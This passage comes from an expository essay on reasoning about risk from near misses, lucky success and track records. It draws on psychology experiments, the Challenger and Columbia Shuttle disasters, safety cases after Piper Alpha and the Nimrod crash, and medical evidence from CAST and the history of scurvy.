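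Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether knowing about near misses affects what people do. Participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive on or wait. The forecast gave a 95 per cent chance of a severe sandstorm, and such a storm had a 40 per cent chance of wrecking the wheels. Dillon and Tinsley gave all participants these figures, but told only one of two groups about earlier near misses, in which the rover had driven through storms unharmed. About three-quarters of that group chose to drive, compared with 13 per cent of the other. The rover was imaginary, which may have made participants bolder than they would be at work.

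One defence of the people who drove on is that they had learned something about the odds. Suppose an engineer thinks a storm is equally likely to have a 40 per cent or a 10 per cent chance of wrecking the wheels, an average risk of 25 per cent. If the rover then survives three storms, which is more likely at the lower rate, she should reduce her estimate of the average risk to about 17 per cent. But if the 40 per cent figure comes from extensive testing, three safe drives should hardly change it, because they would happen by luck about 22 per cent of the time (0.6³).

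Whether the participants' choices were reasonable therefore depends partly on how much they should have trusted the 40 per cent figure. Dillon and Tinsley explain the choices differently by distinguishing the risk people feel from the risk they calculate. On their account, a person can accept that the statistical risk is unchanged and still feel safer after hearing about the near misses.

A near miss does not always make people bolder. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied when near misses lead to complacency and when they lead to action, using hazards such as a hurricane and a storm threatening an oil rig. According to a summary of this research on PreventionWeb, a website about reducing disaster risk, people who see a near miss as a disaster they avoided tend to feel resilient and prepare less for the next hazard,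 while those who see it as a disaster that almost happened may feel vulnerable, which can counteract this effect.

Both interpretations can be partly true. Suppose the walker steps on a mine in the field and it does not go off. This is some evidence that the mines are too old to work, but much stronger evidence that her path has mines on it. She should stop and work out how to leave, even though she has not been hurt so far.

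### Lucky success and acting on purpose

The people who rated the project manager credited him for a result that depended on the sun. Other experiments suggest that people give less credit for luck when they judge whether someone brought about a result on purpose. In *Epistemic Luck, Knowledge-How, and Intentional Action*, Pavese, Henne and Beddor (2023) studied people who acted on beliefs that were true only by luck, like Brown's traveller with the out-of-date timetable.

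In one story, Alvin wants to congratulate whichever colleague got a promotion. A reliable friend tells him it was Ed, and he seems to remember Ed's email address, so he sends a message there addressed to "Our New Supervisor". In fact Susan got the promotion and the address is hers, so Alvin's two mistakes cancel out and his message reaches the right person. In the comparison version, he correctly believes that Susan got the promotion and that the address is hers.

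Participants read one version of one story and rated their agreement with several statements from −50 (strongly disagree) to 50 (strongly agree). In the first study, 478 Americans read Alvin's story or one of two similar ones. Each later study used a single story and had just under 160 participants. The table compares average agreement that the person acted intentionally and that they knew how to do what they did.

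| Story | Intentional: lucky version | Intentional: ordinary version | Knew how: lucky version | Knew how: ordinary version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alvin's email and two similar stories | −10 | 43 | 4 | 40 |
| Losing a lottery on purpose | 2 | 44 | −7 | 39 |
| Leading lost travellers to water | −11 | 28 | −19 | 18 |
| Sending a radio signal at exactly 4 pm | 14 | 44 | 40 | 44 |

In the third story, Mary is guiding a group through a desert. They are lost and running out of water when she sees what looks like water to the north and leads them there. In the lucky version, she has seen a mirage, but there happens to be a hidden pool in the same direction. Mary has the same evidence in both versions, so her choice is equally reasonable in both. But participants were much less willing to say that she intentionally brought the group to water when she had followed a mirage. They could consistently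 say this and still think she chose well, because that is a separate question.

Pavese and colleagues conclude that acting intentionally depends partly on knowing how to bring about the result. They considered several other explanations, including that something goes wrong between the person's intention and the result, as when a man who intends to knock over a glass gets so nervous that his shaking hand knocks it over. They tested this explanation with a story about Alvin, who hates cruises but whose company makes him enter a lottery for one. He picks one number out of a million at random and loses, as he had hoped. Nothing interferes with his plan, but participants were still reluctant to say that he lost intentionally. They readily said so when he knew from a reliable source which number would win and chose a different one.

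It's still possible that losing a lottery isn't something a person can plan. The other two stories avoid this problem, because Mary plans to go north, and the spy in the last story plans to send her signal when the clock shows 4 pm. In the lucky version, the clock stopped exactly 24 hours earlier.

The lottery story also shows that people do not reserve the word "luck" for successes that could easily have been failures. Alvin succeeded by losing, which had a 999,999 in a million chance of happening, so his success was not lucky on the probability account or the modal one. But he had no control over the result in the random version, so the control account seems closest to how participants judged this case. However, participants read that he lost "by pure luck", and the lucky versions of the desert and radio stories contained similar phrases. This wording may have influenced their answers,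 but it can't explain the result for Alvin's email, where luck was not mentioned.

For the radio story, participants agreed almost as strongly that the spy knew how to send the signal on time when her clock had stopped as when it was working. Pavese and colleagues suspected that people were thinking of what she could usually do, since the clock was normally reliable. When they asked 158 new participants about that particular Tuesday, average agreement was 31 for the stopped clock and 46 for the working one. People can therefore think someone's method is reliable while recognising that it failed that day and luck made up for it. The same distinction applies to Pete's match, which lit because of a burst of radiation.

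Luck in finding a method may matter less to people than luck in carrying it out. Pavese and colleagues discuss an experiment by J. Adam Carter, Duncan Pritchard and Joshua Shepherd, in which Charlie wants to learn how to change a light bulb. Pranksters have filled a library shelf with fake repair manuals, and he happens to take the only genuine one. Participants tended to agree that he knows how to change a bulb. Pavese and colleagues doubt that this is a clear case of the luck that rules out knowledge, because participants without philosophical training also tended to say that Charlie knew the method would work. But the judgment that he knows how to change a bulb also makes sense in terms of reliability. Charlie could easily have picked a fake manual, so his first success will be lucky given how he chose the manual, but he can then use the method again and again.

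### Better wheels with no better theory

Charlie's manual explains what to do, but methods can also improve when nobody has an explanation to pass on. In 2019, Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi tested this in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*. Participants tried to make a wheel roll down a sloping track as fast as possible by sliding the weight on each of its four spokes towards the hub or the rim.

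The wheel rolls faster when its weights are near the hub, because it is easier to set spinning, and an uneven arrangement can also help by giving it a push at the start. Participants worked in chains of five. Each person had five tries, and the next person then saw the last two arrangements and how fast the wheel had rolled with each. Afterwards, participants looked at pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster, to test whether they understood how a change would affect the wheel.

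The wheels became faster from one person to the next, but later participants did no better on the test than earlier ones. They could make a good wheel because they had inherited one and could keep the changes that helped and drop the rest. Like Taleb's cook, they lost little when a change failed, since a slow wheel used up only one try.

In other chains, participants could also leave the next person a written theory of how the wheel worked, but this did not make the wheels improve any faster. Most theories covered only one of the two effects, and people who inherited such a theory tended to explore that effect and neglect the other. A partial explanation can therefore discourage people from trying things it leaves out.

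In *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* (2021), François Osiurak and colleagues challenged the experiment's main conclusion. They repeated part of the experiment and found that people's understanding did improve as the wheels got faster. They concluded that the ability to reason about how physical things work is important for improving technology, and that copying and keeping small improvements are not enough to explain how technology improves.

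A defender of the 2019 study can answer that understanding may result from improvement instead of causing it. Someone who inherits a fast wheel sees a good arrangement and may learn from it why it works. Because the results conflict, we can't safely say that understanding stays the same as a technology improves. But people may still be able to improve something without first understanding it.

The wheel is an easy case for trial and error. Participants got a clear measurement within seconds, the track stayed the same, and a bad design hurt nobody. Going by the original results, if someone had made the track steeper or covered it with sand, the last person in the chain would have had a fast wheel but no better idea than the first person of how to adapt it. The experiment gives little support to a plan that has to work the first time.

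### Assuming what the plan needs

Raymond Arnold, who runs workshops on planning, gave people a task of this harder kind using *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which players change the rules of each level by pushing words around. Players can normally experiment freely, but Arnold asked participants to look at the level without moving anything, write a complete plan, give each step a probability and try to succeed on the first attempt.

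He describes three people in detail, all junior researchers in AI safety, whom he saw separately. Two were new to the game and managed the first few levels without much trouble. The third had played before and started from a later level. When they reached a hard level, each decided that it was impossible unless some assumption about the game was true. They admitted that they wouldn't normally have thought the assumption likely, but they gave it a probability of about 70 per cent. All three plans failed. Each person then found another assumption that the level seemed to require, again gave it about 70 per cent, and failed again. After three attempts each, all nine of their predictions had been wrong.

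If the estimates had been accurate and the attempts independent, the chance of nine failures in a row would have been about 1 in 50,000. But the attempts were not independent, because there were only three people and each was stuck on a single level. Arnold had no comparison group, wrote his account from memory several months later, and didn't know whether the three had ever practised estimating probabilities. His girlfriend saw similar overconfidence when she ran the exercise with another group. In Arnold's later session with some more experienced people, one person solved the level on the first try, and another failed but had given a suitably low chance of success. A third made three attempts, giving each about a 50 per cent chance, and was surprised each time by what went wrong.

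Readers of his account disagreed about what it shows. One pointed out that the players had a good reason to believe unlikely assumptions. Somebody designed the level, so it has a solution, and if it can be solved only when an assumption is true, then that assumption must be true. The logic is sound, and on this view the players' mistake was to think that they had ruled out every other solution. The same reader added that people facing a real problem may not be justified even in assuming that it can be solved, because nobody has promised that it can.

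Others replied that the players should still have given much lower figures, since they could easily have overlooked something. We can work out how sure of their search they would have needed to be. Suppose an assumption has a 10 per cent chance of being true when considered on its own, and would make the level solvable if it was. Suppose there is also a separate chance m that the player has missed some other solution. Given that the level can be solved, the chance that the assumption is true is:

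0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × m)

If the player thinks there is an even chance that she has missed something, this comes to about 18 per cent. To reach 70 per cent, she has to be more than 95 per cent sure that she has missed nothing (m below 5 per cent). After failing once in this way, she has direct evidence that her searches miss things, so she should raise m before trying again. The three players hardly lowered their estimates. One went down to 60 per cent.

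Another reader objected that if the exercise shows that abstract reasoning about unfamiliar things is unreliable, people should distrust arguments that a plan will end in disaster as much as arguments that it will work. One answer was that the players were overconfident in exactly the assumptions their plans needed, which is a reason to be especially suspicious of estimates that support someone's own plan. Another was that a plan often needs many things to go right, as the climbers' plan did. The second answer applies only to plans that cannot recover when one part fails.

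Some readers thought the main lesson was to avoid problems that allow only one attempt, since even competent people usually fail the first time. This is good advice when such problems can be avoided. One reader also suggested a better test, in which some levels have no solution and players must either solve each level or prove that it is impossible. This would help distinguish players who had good reason to believe a solution existed from those who believed it because they needed one.

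## Space Shuttle flights that succeeded before the disasters

Engineers on NASA's Space Shuttle programme had an advantage over Arnold's puzzle players because the same kind of vehicle flew repeatedly. Ships usually recovered the booster rockets from the sea after a flight, so engineers could take them apart and see how close they had come to failing. The Shuttle flew 24 times without losing a crew. On the 25th flight, on 28 January 1986, *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch and all seven astronauts died.

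### Seals that burned and held

The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, traced the loss to a joint in the right-hand booster. Each booster consisted of steel segments, some of which workers connected at the launch site with field joints. Two rubber O-rings, each about 7 mm thick, ran around every field joint, with putty in front of them to keep the heat away. When the fuel lit, rising pressure was supposed to push the first ring into the gap between the metal parts and seal it. The second ring was a backup.

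Tests in 1977 showed that the metal parts moved apart at ignition, although the designers had expected them to press together. The rings therefore had to spring outwards fast enough to follow the metal. The Commission found that an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center called the design unacceptable that year, and that a Marshall memo in 1978 warned of catastrophic failure. The manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, disagreed, and nobody redesigned the joint. In 1982 Marshall's managers accepted that the second ring might not seal once the pressure reached 40 per cent of its maximum. NASA then listed the joint as a part that had no reliable backup and could destroy the Shuttle if it failed, and waived its rule requiring a backup.

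Nobody had expected hot gas to reach the rings, but on the second flight it did. The table lists four of the flights on which the gas damaged rings. Some of the damage listed was to similar rings where the nozzle joined the booster.

| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | Why the Shuttle flew again |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | Gas had burned away 1.3 mm of a first ring | Nobody raised it at the review before the next flight |
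| 41-B, February 1984 | Gas had burned first rings in two joints | Analysts calculated that burning could remove at most 2.3 mm, and a ring with a 2.4 mm cut had sealed in a test |
| 51-C, January 1985 | Soot had passed the first ring in two field joints, and heat had reached a second ring | The exposure was brief and there was a backup ring |
| 51-B, April 1985 | A first ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed and had lost 4.3 mm; the second had lost 0.8 mm | A leak check at higher pressure would reveal a ring that could not seal |

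NASA justified flying after 51-C by relying on a backup that it had officially stopped counting on two years earlier. It had accepted burned rings mainly because of a calculated maximum for the damage, but the damage on 51-B was nearly twice that maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, responded by placing a formal constraint on further launches. He then waived it for each of the next six flights, and again for *Challenger*'s last flight.

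Mulloy told the Commission that the calculation assumed a ring that sealed, and this ring never had. Putty could hide a faulty ring during a low-pressure leak check, so he expected a higher-pressure check to find the next faulty ring. His explanation was plausible, but the higher pressure also blew holes in the putty, through which jets of hot gas could reach the rings. As technicians raised the pressure of the nozzle check from 50 to 100 and then to 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with problems in the nozzle rings rose from 12 to 56 and then to 88 per cent.

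These flights were near misses, and managers mostly treated them the way participants in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments treated the spacecraft that survived because of the position of the sun. Thiokol described the damage as "not desirable but is acceptable".

### The night before the launch

Forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) at *Challenger*'s launch time. On the coldest previous launch, 51-C, the joints had been at 53°F (12°C), and engineers had found jet-black grease between the rings. In flight, a ring had to seal within a fraction of a second. After 51-C, Thiokol measured how well the rubber kept contact with metal that moved away from it. The ring kept contact at 100°F, lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and at 50°F had not regained it after ten minutes, when the test ended.

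On the evening of 27 January, staff at Thiokol in Utah, at Marshall and at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida discussed the cold by telephone. The Commission reconstructed the conversation from their testimony. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, argued that cold would slow the first ring until it was too late for the second to take over. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F.

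Someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he said he couldn't. Someone else pointed out that soot had also passed an O-ring on a flight at 75°F. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch, but he would not launch against it. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one, and that the limit might delay the launch until April.

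Thiokol's staff left the call to talk among themselves. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, repeated their objections, and according to Boisjoly no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Jerry Mason, the senior manager, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then reversed the recommendation. The two NASA officials with the final say over the launch never heard about the dispute.

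Boisjoly testified that the engineers had to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". Lund similarly said that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly, and that he did not realise until days later that the roles had switched that evening. The reviews before a launch normally applied the positive-reason standard, but this meeting applied the no-known-flaw standard, in a form especially hard on the doubters. The engineers had named a flaw, explained how it could destroy the Shuttle, and brought test results and photographs. Their managers still went ahead because the engineers had not proved that the joint would fail.

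No engineer could have proved that all six field joints would fail in the cold. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of them held on launch day.

The managers had some evidence for launching. In two tests at 30°F, a ring had sealed under pressure, though in a test device and not in a real joint. Thiokol's limit of 53°F was only the temperature of the coldest flight so far, so Mulloy could fairly ask why it should be the limit. But uncertainty about the true limit was a reason to wait for warmer weather or run more tests. NASA was not in a desperate situation, since a delay would have taken time and money but kept the crew safe on the ground.

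### What the safe flights could show

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the Commission's report, Feynman attacked the reasoning from earlier flights. On flight 51-C, gas had burned a ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring failed only when someone cut it to a depth of one full radius, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge. A bridge built to carry three times the expected load has a safety factor of three. But if the expected load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing, because the beams were not designed to crack. The rings were not designed to burn either, so he considered the burning a sign that something was wrong, from which no one could infer safety.

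Feynman's argument depended on how much the damage varied between flights and between joints. Nobody knew why it varied, so nobody could say what would stop it from being three times as deep next time. Analysts predicted the damage with a formula fitted to data on a similar material, but some of those data points were twice or half what the formula predicted. Feynman compared the managers to someone playing Russian roulette who takes comfort from surviving the first shot.

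He also wrote that having escaped a danger before does not guarantee safety unless someone completely understands the danger. This would be too strict as a general rule, because it would also forbid the patient to take a remedy that cures nine people in ten for unknown reasons. But the remedy does what doctors expect, while the rings kept doing something their designers had not expected. This undermined the calculations that had been the original reason for trusting the rings. A long enough track record in similar conditions could have provided another reason to trust them.

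The Shuttle's 24 successful flights were far too few to show that it was safe. By the rule of three, they were consistent with a loss rate as high as about 12 per cent. NASA's managers put the risk at about 1 in 100,000 per flight and its working engineers at about 1 in 100. Even if the engineers were right, 24 safe flights in a row had a 79 per cent chance of happening, so the record gave hardly any reason to believe the managers instead.

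Feynman found more useful evidence in the history of other solid-fuel rockets. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. He thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design, and that great care might bring it below 1 in 100. But every Shuttle flight needed two such rockets. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew, and said they preferred engineering judgment to numerical probabilities. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, a former head of reliability at NASA, as saying that "statistics don't count for anything". By the time NASA retired the Shuttle in 2011, it had lost two of 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

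Statistics could also have helped on the night before the launch. The managers looked at the temperatures of the flights with damaged field joints and saw no pattern, because these ranged from 53°F to 75°F. The Commission added the flights without damage. All four launches at 63°F or below had damaged field joints, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. Engineers had been able to inspect the boosters from 23 of these flights. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest would all be among the seven with damage was:

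7/23 × 6/22 × 5/21 × 4/20 ≈ 0.4%

The data available before the Challenger accident gave a reason to wait for warmer weather, even if no one understood how cold affects rubber. In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used only these data to estimate the risk of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F (−1°C), the temperature of the joints at launch. Their estimate was at least 13 per cent. They estimated that waiting until 60°F would have reduced the risk to about 2 per cent.

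Damage short of catastrophe was much more likely. *Synthetic Priors* (2026) gives an 87 per cent chance of at least one damaged ring at 31°F, with an uncertainty range of 62 to 99 per cent. The range is wide because all such estimates extend a curve far beyond the flight data used to fit it. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data*, call the extrapolation enormous. But the decision didn't depend on the exact figure, since even a 5 per cent risk would have been far too high to accept for the sake of avoiding a short delay.

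If the true risk was close to 13 per cent, *Challenger* would probably have returned safely. Mulloy could then have cited 25 successful flights, including one at 31°F, to the next engineer who worried about the cold.

### Foam strikes before *Columbia*

NASA redesigned the joint, but Boisjoly, in *NASA, Morton Thiokol Must Rethink Risk*, complained that neither organisation had adequately rethought how it assessed risk. The Shuttle then flew 87 times without a loss. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off *Columbia*'s fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing. Sixteen days later, as the Shuttle re-entered the atmosphere, hot gas entered the wing through the hole, and all seven astronauts died.

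The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described a history of foam loss much like that of the O-rings. NASA's original requirements did not allow the external tank to shed debris, but it had shed foam on at least 65 of the 79 flights with usable pictures. Technicians repaired the dents in the orbiters' heat-resistant tiles after each flight, and managers came to see foam as a maintenance problem. Feynman had already noticed NASA treating cracked turbine blades in the Shuttle's main engines the same way. It stopped counting a crack as a failure and counted only a broken blade, so cracks became a maintenance problem too.

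People had worried about the heat shield for years. In the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell recalls that when NASA let her study parts of the Shuttle in 1988, she chose the tiles because the head of mission safety and some astronauts were concerned about them. But few people had predicted that light foam could break the hard front edge of a wing. After the accident, investigators fired a piece of foam at a wing panel and made a hole about 40 cm across.

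While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers asked for photographs of the wing, but managers did not obtain any. The board noted that the engineers had to prove the situation was unsafe, when the usual requirement was to prove it was safe. Boisjoly had said the same about the meeting he attended 17 years earlier.

Some managers also believed that nothing could be done about a damaged wing. At the board's request, NASA later worked out what it might have tried. Technicians working round the clock might have launched another Shuttle, *Atlantis*, before *Columbia*'s crew ran out of the supplies that cleaned their air. This would have exposed four more astronauts to the same danger from foam. *Columbia*'s crew might also have tried to plug the hole with metal and bags of water that would freeze. Both plans were unlikely to work, and nobody should have considered either on an ordinary mission. They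 were worth attempting with a hole in the wing, because returning normally meant almost certain death. But the managers could find out that the situation was desperate only by looking at the wing.

### How damage becomes acceptable

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA's managers had mostly followed safety rules, although many people believed they had knowingly broken them to keep to their schedule. She attributed the trouble to what she called the normalization of deviance. Engineers saw something unexpected, recognised it as a risk, analysed it, found grounds for calling it acceptable, and recommended another flight. The flight's safe return seemed to confirm their analysis, and the latest damage became part of the experience with which they compared the next case. Mulloy similarly said that in his own reviews he asked whether the latest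 observation was within the "experience base", which grew whenever the Shuttle survived something worse.

Vaughan also warned against hindsight. Many other parts of the Shuttle could have destroyed it if they failed, and managers had to decide which warnings mattered without knowing which one would come true. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who know how a historical event ended consider the ending more predictable, and the details that pointed to it more relevant, than readers who don't know the ending.

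The figures on temperature illustrate her point. They look striking partly because we know to look at temperature. Someone searching the records in 1985 could also have looked at humidity, the putty or the pressure of the leak checks. All four cold flights came after technicians had raised the leak-check pressure in the field joints to 200 pounds per square inch, which may have caused some of the damage. Six of the 15 earlier flights with that pressure had damaged field joints. The chance that these six would include the four coldest by luck was about 1 per cent, compared with 0.4 per cent for the whole record. Allowing for the pressure weakens the pattern, but it is still hard to dismiss.

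Hindsight can't explain the warnings written before the accident. In July 1985 Boisjoly told Lund in a memo that if a field joint failed the way the nozzle joint on 51-B had, it would be "a jump ball" whether the second ring held, and people could die. In October his colleague Robert Ebeling wrote "HELP!" at the start of a report on the struggling effort to fix the seals. These warnings are also a problem for Vaughan's account, because Boisjoly and Ebeling had seen the same flights as the managers and had not come to regard the damage as normal. One answer is that even Boisjoly had partly accepted the damage, since he told the Commission that test results had made him comfortable with continuing to fly in normal temperatures.

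We can accept Vaughan's explanation and still hold individuals responsible, although some readers object that it leaves nobody responsible, since everyone was following the local culture. The culture can explain why Mulloy thought his waivers were reasonable, but we can still blame him for not telling the officials above him about the dispute.

A harder objection is that every organisation relaxes some limits as it gains experience, and that people call this normalization of deviance only when a disaster follows. Engineers often do learn that an early limit was too cautious. We can distinguish such learning from normalization of deviance without knowing the outcome by checking whether the analysis that justified the last flight predicted what engineers found afterwards. Thiokol's calculation failed this test nine months before *Challenger*, when an O-ring eroded by nearly twice the supposed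 maximum. Another safe landing could not restore confidence in the calculation. Engineers had to explain why it had failed and test that explanation in conditions like those of the next launch.

### Safety cases

Lund failed to notice when the burden of proof moved, and a formal procedure can make such a change harder to miss. The best-known such procedure came out of the Piper Alpha disaster. On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the North Sea oil and gas platform and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that the night shift had probably started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve. Government inspectors had visited the platform shortly before and found little wrong. Cullen thought their inspections were too superficial to test how the company managed safety.

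In his 1990 report, Cullen recommended that the operator of every offshore platform submit a safety case to the regulator, as operators of nuclear and large chemical plants in Britain already did in some form. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain introduced the requirement offshore by regulation in 1992, and an operator could not run a platform without an accepted safety case.

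The argument usually starts from one broad claim and divides it into narrower ones. An operator might claim that the danger to workers from fire is as low as is reasonably practicable. To support this, it could argue that gas leaks will be rare, detectors will find them quickly, and everyone can reach a shelter that will stay habitable until rescue comes. Each claim needs evidence, such as a test, a calculation or a maintenance record, and the operator has to explain why the evidence supports it. For the shelter, it might have to show how long the walls resist fire and how long a helicopter takes to arrive.

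This turns the positive-reason standard into a legal duty. A long record of a valve working in similar conditions can also be evidence, so no one is required to understand everything. A safety case for *Challenger*'s launch would have needed evidence that the joints would seal at 31°F. The coldest test firing of a complete booster that Mulloy could cite was at 40°F, so the safety case would have had either a visible gap or an explanation of why the rings would still work when they were colder.

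People can also write a safety case without doing this thinking. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod surveillance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the independent Nimrod Review, reported in 2009 that fuel had probably reached a very hot air pipe. The design had put the aircraft at risk of such a fire for decades. Between 2001 and 2005, the manufacturer BAE Systems, the military team responsible for the Nimrod and the consultancy QinetiQ produced a safety case that should have identified the danger.

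BAE Systems handed over its part of the Nimrod safety case with about 40 per cent of the hazards still open and 30 per cent unclassified. The safety case described fuel leaks as improbable, although an air force inquiry counted about 40 a year across the fleet. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork to document that belief, although its purpose was to find out whether the aircraft was safe.

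Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that the format encourages this, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She recommends that engineers try to show how the system could be unsafe. Haddon-Cave proposed changing the name to "risk case" for a similar reason. Supporters of safety cases can answer that the Nimrod team did the work badly, and that a competent reviewer would have rejected it. The team did have an independent reviewer, QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that it had endorsed the safety case without examining it properly.

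## Unexplained treatments and last-resort treatments in medicine

Drug companies need a regulator's approval to sell a medicine, but they don't have to explain why it works. *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* notes that the US Food and Drug Administration can approve a drug without knowing its mechanism of action, the biological interaction that produces its effect, if the drug is safe and has some benefit. For example, researchers still do not fully understand how metformin, a standard treatment for type 2 diabetes, works. Aspirin had been on sale for about seventy years when the pharmacologist John Vane worked out in 1971 how it relieves pain.

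According to *Identifying Mechanism-of-Action Targets for Drugs and Probes*, 7 per cent of approved drugs have no known primary target (the molecule in the body on which a drug mainly acts), and up to 18 per cent have no well-defined mechanism. Some of these targets may be easy to identify, since the same analysis readily predicted targets for many of the drugs. In *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, which covers only newer drugs, Lau and Seifert (2025) classed the mechanism as unclear for 49 of the 583 drugs (8 per cent) that the FDA approved between 2013 and 2023, and for 12 of the 424 (3 per cent) approved by the European Medicines Agency (EMA).

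Since 1962, American law has required companies to show in well-controlled studies that a drug works. They usually begin by giving it to a few dozen people to find a tolerable dose, and end by comparing it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. Researchers assign patients to the treatments at random, so the two groups should be similar in age, severity of illness and everything else, including things nobody has thought to measure. If far more people recover in the group given the drug, the drug is very probably the reason. That result satisfies the positive-reason standard, even if nobody knows what the drug does inside the body.

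### A convincing mechanism and a deadly result

The opposite case, a drug with a convincing mechanism but no proper trial, is more dangerous than it looks. In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. They had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, and it seemed obvious that these would save lives. Many doctors were already prescribing them when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in 1987.

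The doctors in CAST first gave each patient one of three drugs and checked that it suppressed the extra beats. It did so in about three-quarters of patients, and only these patients went on to receive either the drug or a placebo. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 people taking encainide or flecainide had died (8.3 per cent), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5 per cent). The organisers stopped this part of the trial in April 1989. They continued with the third drug, moricizine, until August 1991, when they stopped that part too because of excess deaths, according to a trial record published by Veeva.

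Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, called the results "especially surprising" because these patients had only a moderate risk of dying from an abnormal rhythm. The drugs reduced extra beats in everyone in the trial, as doctors expected. But they can also cause more dangerous rhythms, especially in a damaged heart, and this harm outweighed any benefit.

A doctor could not have discovered this from her own practice. If she had given the drugs to 20 such patients for ten months, one or two would likely have died instead of about one, and she would probably have blamed the original heart attacks. Every test of a patient's heartbeat would have seemed to confirm that the treatment was working.

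CAST shows a danger of relying on mechanisms, even though the mechanism in this case was wrong. The doctors did not know when the drugs would stop working, and they could not tell beforehand that their explanation was incomplete, because an incomplete explanation can be just as convincing as a complete one. Most drugs have a plausible mechanism by the time a company tests them on people, yet the trade group BIO estimated that only about 8 per cent of those that entered human trials between 2011 and 2020 would reach the American market. Some of the rest failed for commercial reasons, but many did not work or were not safe.

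A mechanism can still help researchers choose which drugs to test and help doctors decide whether a trial's result applies to a patient unlike those in it. Doctors still prescribe flecainide for some rhythm disorders in people whose hearts are otherwise healthy, partly because they now know more about when it is dangerous.

Regulators can also disagree about how far to trust a mechanism. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease because it cleared deposits of a protein called amyloid from the brain. As Lau and Seifert recount, the manufacturer had stopped both of its large trials early because they seemed unlikely to succeed, and later analyses of the data were inconsistent. The EMA rejected the drug, partly because it found too little evidence that removing amyloid helped patients. A related drug, lecanemab, did modestly slow patients' decline in a later trial, so the FDA's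 theory may have been partly right. That trial was a reason to expect lecanemab to help, but it could not show that aducanumab did.

### How the navy lost its cure for scurvy

Trials can show that a treatment works without showing which part of it matters. The Royal Navy learned this from scurvy, which rotted sailors' gums, reopened their old wounds and often killed them. In May 1747 James Lind, the surgeon of HMS *Salisbury*, put twelve sailors with scurvy on the same basic diet and gave each pair a different remedy: cider, dilute sulphuric acid, vinegar, seawater, a spicy paste, or two oranges and a lemon a day. The fruit ran out after six days, but by then one of the two men eating it was fit for duty and the other was recovering well.

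This was good evidence for such a small trial, though far from conclusive. If two of the twelve men would have recovered quickly whatever they took, there was a one in eleven chance that they would be in the same pair, since each man had one partner among the eleven others.

Lind thought scurvy came from damp air blocking the pores of the skin, and he saw fruit as only one remedy among several. In *A Treatise of the Scurvy* (1753), he recommended boiling citrus juice down to a syrup that would keep at sea. We now know that a lack of vitamin C causes scurvy and that heating destroys much of the vitamin. The navy did not adopt lemon juice until 1795, after a campaign by the physician Gilbert Blane. The naval hospital at Haslar admitted more than a thousand sailors with scurvy in 1780, but almost none by 1806.

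The navy now had a reliable treatment and a long track record, but no correct explanation. Many doctors thought the acid in lemons cured scurvy. In the 1860s the navy switched from Mediterranean lemons to limes from British colonies in the West Indies. This seemed safe, since limes are at least as acidic. But fresh lime juice has only about a quarter of the power of lemon juice to prevent scurvy, and the bottled juice that sailors drank had hardly any.

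Nobody noticed the problem with lime juice at first, because steamships had made voyages so short that sailors would have stayed free of scurvy even without it. Polar expeditions were the real test. On the British Arctic Expedition of 1875–76, led by George Nares, about half the men developed scurvy. An inquiry blamed Nares for sending out sledging parties without lime juice, although some men who had drunk it regularly also fell ill.

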